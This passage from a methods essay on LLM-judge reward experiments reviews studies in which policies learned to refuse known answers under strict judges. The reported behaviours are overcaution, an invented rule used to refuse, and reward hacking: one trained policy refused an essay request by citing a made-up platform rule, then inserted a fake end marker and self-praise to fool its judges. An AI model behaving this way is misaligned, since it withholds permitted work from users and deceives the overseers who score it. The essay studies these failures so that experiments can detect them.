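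At the 35% cut, an OLMo judge would have rejected 84% of the former-state capitals that Llama knew and 46% of the present-day ones. The policy trained with that judge widened the gap, refusing 89% of the former-state capitals and 5% of the present-day ones. A majority vote of five judges did not solve the problem, because the judges gave low scores to many of the same answers. At the same strictness, the panel still removed 95% of the former-state capitals for Llama and 85% for Qwen.

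### How much came from strictness

The strict judge used the 35% cut and the informed judge used its default threshold, so the contrast between 98% and 0% can't be attributed solely to giving the judge the correct answer. Yue and Vance also ran the informed judge at the 35% cut, so the effects of the two changes can be compared. The table shows the share of known former-state capitals that each policy refused. The two figures for the strict informed judge come from the refusal counts in the paper's appendix.

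| Evaluator | Qwen policy | Llama policy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen judge without the reference, default threshold | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen judge with the reference, default threshold | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen judge without the reference, 35% cut | 82% | 98% |
| Qwen judge with the reference, 35% cut | 24% | 73% |
| Random rejections, similar abstention to the strict judge without the reference | 18% | 54% |

At the default threshold, the reference made no difference to these refusals, but it lowered Llama's wrong answers on new PopQA questions from 18% to 9%. At the 35% cut, it reduced refusals by 58 percentage points for Qwen but only 25 for Llama. Most of Llama's refusals remained even when the judge had the correct answer, because such a strict judge still has to reject more than half of the right answers.

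The informed figures at the 35% cut come from only two runs per policy, and Llama's 98% is close to the maximum. Comparing refusal rates for former-state and present-day capitals measures the judge's selectivity better, because general caution affects both. Without the reference, the strict judge widened the gap between these rates by 61 percentage points more than random rejections did for Qwen, and by 50 points more for Llama. With the reference, the differences were 0 and 22 points. The missing reference therefore explains much of the judge's bias against former states, though not all of Llama's refusals.

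Less strict judging also did harm. When the Qwen judge accepted as many answers as the answer key, Llama refused 42% of the former-state capitals, compared with 5% under random rejections. But single runs ranged from 10% to 68%, and two of the other judges removed only 3% and 7% at this setting.

### Why overall scores hide the loss

Accuracy and abstention rates average over all kinds of question, so they can hide a change in one kind. In the experiment with 12 edited verdicts, the policies that stopped answering questions about the capitals of former states abstained on 6% of new PopQA questions, and those that kept answering them abstained on 8%. The average reward of the two groups differed by less than three points. The ordinary test set contained only 11 former-state capitals that Llama knew, so refusing all of them would raise its abstention rate by about 1.5 points, which small changes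 elsewhere can easily offset.

Across all three datasets, policies trained with judges at the 35% cut refused 25.5 known answers per hundred new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with equally strict random rejections. The judges hardly changed the number of refusals but shifted them toward the kinds of question the judges scored low.

An experimenter studying misleading behaviour should therefore also break down the false-positive rate by kind of question. A judge without the source text might be easy to mislead about a character's motives but not about dates, and the average would not show this difference.

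Yue and Vance measured abstention and error but did not test whether wrong answers became more convincing. Their policies could write at most 32 tokens and did not argue for their answers. The study shows how to separate what an evaluator knows from how strictly it judges, but not how much either contributes to misleading behaviour.

The judge that trained a policy accepted its wrong answers more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points on training questions but only 3 on new ones. Rewarding a particular wrong answer therefore had little effect beyond its own question. But when an evaluator rewarded long answers, the policy gave longer answers to new questions too, in all eight runs. Like length, a persuasive style can be used on any question, so it may well spread in the same way.

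### When the judge reasons before scoring

An informed evaluator may also reason differently, for example by comparing an answer with the reference instead of judging whether it sounds right. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* tests the effect of changing a judge's reasoning without changing the information it can access. Its tasks were general instructions, such as requests for essays, which have no answer key. The researchers used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard for smaller judges to imitate.

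The smaller judges were Qwen3 models that scored outputs from 0 to 9. Non-reasoning judges learned to give the score immediately. Reasoning judges first learned to reproduce the large model's written reasoning along with its scores, then received further training. Each judge then supplied the reward for training three policies.

Policies trained with non-reasoning judges earned nearly the maximum score from those judges, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually collapsed. A larger judge only delayed the collapse. Policies trained with 4B and 8B reasoning judges earned increasingly high scores from gpt-oss-120b, which seemed to show real improvement.

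The researchers then read the outputs of the highest-scoring policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B with the 4B reasoning judge. When asked for an essay about good habits, it refused, citing a made-up platform rule against essays. It then added a marker suggesting that its response had ended, followed by a note praising the refusal as correct. The researchers inspected roughly 100 outputs and found the same strategy in all of them.

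The high scores therefore came from deceiving the judges rather than from better answers. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge not used in training. On the creative-writing section of the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, this 8B policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The researchers rewrote the prompt for gpt-oss-120b several times to warn it about such outputs, but it still did not detect them. The other two policies had lower benchmark scores.

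Agreement with the large model before policy training did not predict this outcome. The non-reasoning 14B judge scored 87.8 on agreement, slightly above the 4B reasoning judge's 85.9. An 8B judge that had learned to reason without examples from gpt-oss-120b scored 86.0, but gpt-oss-120b's scores for its policies fell, as they did for the non-reasoning judges' policies. Judges that learned to copy the large model's reasoning may have picked up some of its weaknesses, so that outputs that fooled them also fooled the large model.

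The researchers also gave a non-reasoning 14B judge a marking guide that gpt-oss-120b had written for each instruction. The judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b improved, but the policies trained with it still ended up exploiting it.

This is a problem for any experiment that uses another LLM judge to decide whether the informed run worked. Checking against an answer key would catch an output that gives no answer, but tasks without a key need people to read a sample of outputs. The sample should come from the end of training, because the policies' scores with gpt-oss-120b rose slowly until about step 700 to 1,000 and then much faster. Someone who read outputs only up to step 500 might have seen nothing unusual.

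### An equally strict uninformed evaluator

An experimenter who has already trained with an informed and an uninformed evaluator should add a run in which the uninformed evaluator accepts as many of the starting policy's outputs as the informed one. In the earlier invented example, the false-positive rate rose by 25 points in the uninformed run and 7 in the informed run. Suppose the uninformed evaluator was more lenient, and that making it stricter reduces the rise to 15 points. Strictness then accounts for 10 points of the 18-point difference between the original runs, and information accounts for the other 8. The difference-in-differences calculation and the separate evaluator that measures the false-positive rate stay the same.

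The acceptance rate should not be far below the share of outputs that are correct. Otherwise even the informed evaluator has to reject many correct answers, as it did at the 35% cut. The effect of information may vary with strictness, so the experimenter can compare both evaluators at two levels of strictness if the budget allows.

Evaluators that are equally strict at the start of training can differ in strictness later. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) trained models on arithmetic using a grading program that also accepted wrong answers close to the right one. Within about 50 steps, the program was accepting nearly every wrong answer, because the policy had learned to give answers close to the right one. When the program allowed errors only above or only below the correct number, it accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but the policy ended up less accurate.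 Experimenters should therefore match acceptance and error rates at the start and record them throughout training.

### An equally strict random evaluator

A random evaluator makes errors as often as the uninformed judge, but its errors follow no pattern that the policy can learn. If the judge accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, the random evaluator checks the answer key and then accepts right answers with probability 0.8 and wrong ones with probability 0.4. On a policy that is right half the time, both accept 60% of outputs.

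Accepting 60% of all outputs at random would be a poor control, because right answers would be rewarded no more often than wrong ones. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic grading, Gupta and Joshi (2026) show that random errors multiply the learning signal by the difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. That difference is 0.4 in this example, but zero if acceptance doesn't depend on correctness. Algorithms such as GRPO that divide by the spread of rewards introduce a further factor.

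According to Gupta and Joshi, random errors mostly slow learning, though they can also lower final accuracy when training time is limited. Errors that the policy can learn to trigger do more damage. If misleading behaviour appears with the uninformed judge but not with the random evaluator, the number of errors alone doesn't explain it, and the policy is probably exploiting a pattern in the judge's errors.

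The experimenter also has to decide whether to draw a random verdict once for each pair of question and answer or redraw it every time the pair is judged. Zhang points out that a test suite accepts the same wrong program on every attempt, so its errors do not average out as redrawn ones do. An LLM judge with a fixed threshold is similarly consistent. Drawing the verdict once and reusing it therefore imitates these evaluators more closely.

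When an evaluator's verdicts are fixed, testing on new questions is essential. Yue and Vance built an evaluator that accepted a fixed, arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After training, it accepted 83% to 85% of the policies' wrong answers on training questions, because the policies had memorised which wrong answers earned a reward. On new questions it accepted 35% to 36%, as expected by chance. An experimenter who measured the false-positive rate only on training questions could mistake this memorisation for a general skill at misleading.

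### A more capable evaluator without the context

Misleading behaviour may disappear with a more capable evaluator even if that evaluator lacks the context. In Wang's experiments, the larger judge in each of three model families was fooled less than the smaller one, though none had a reference answer. If the informed evaluator is also a more capable model, its advantage may come from its ability rather than the context. The extra run therefore uses a more capable model but withholds the context.

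A more capable model may know the answers to trivia questions without being given them. Sonnet had no reference answers, but the policies it trained refused none of the former-state capitals they had known, the same result as with the informed judge at its default threshold, so Sonnet was in effect informed too. A question about an unfamiliar story is a better test, as long as the stronger model cannot answer it without the text.

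Another way to improve an evaluator is to have a second model criticise each answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a policy learned both to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to criticise its own solutions for a weaker judge. Neither the judge nor the critic had the correct answers. The policy's best accuracy was 72.6% without criticism, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when an answer key supplied the reward, so criticism closed about 45% of the gap. The judge also stayed reliable for much longer with criticism.

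The critic's criticisms had to be limited to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, they grew much longer and the critic won nearly every time, because the judge favoured longer text. A run with a critic therefore needs its own check for misleading behaviour, covering both correct answers that the critic persuades the judge to reject and wrong answers that the judge accepts.
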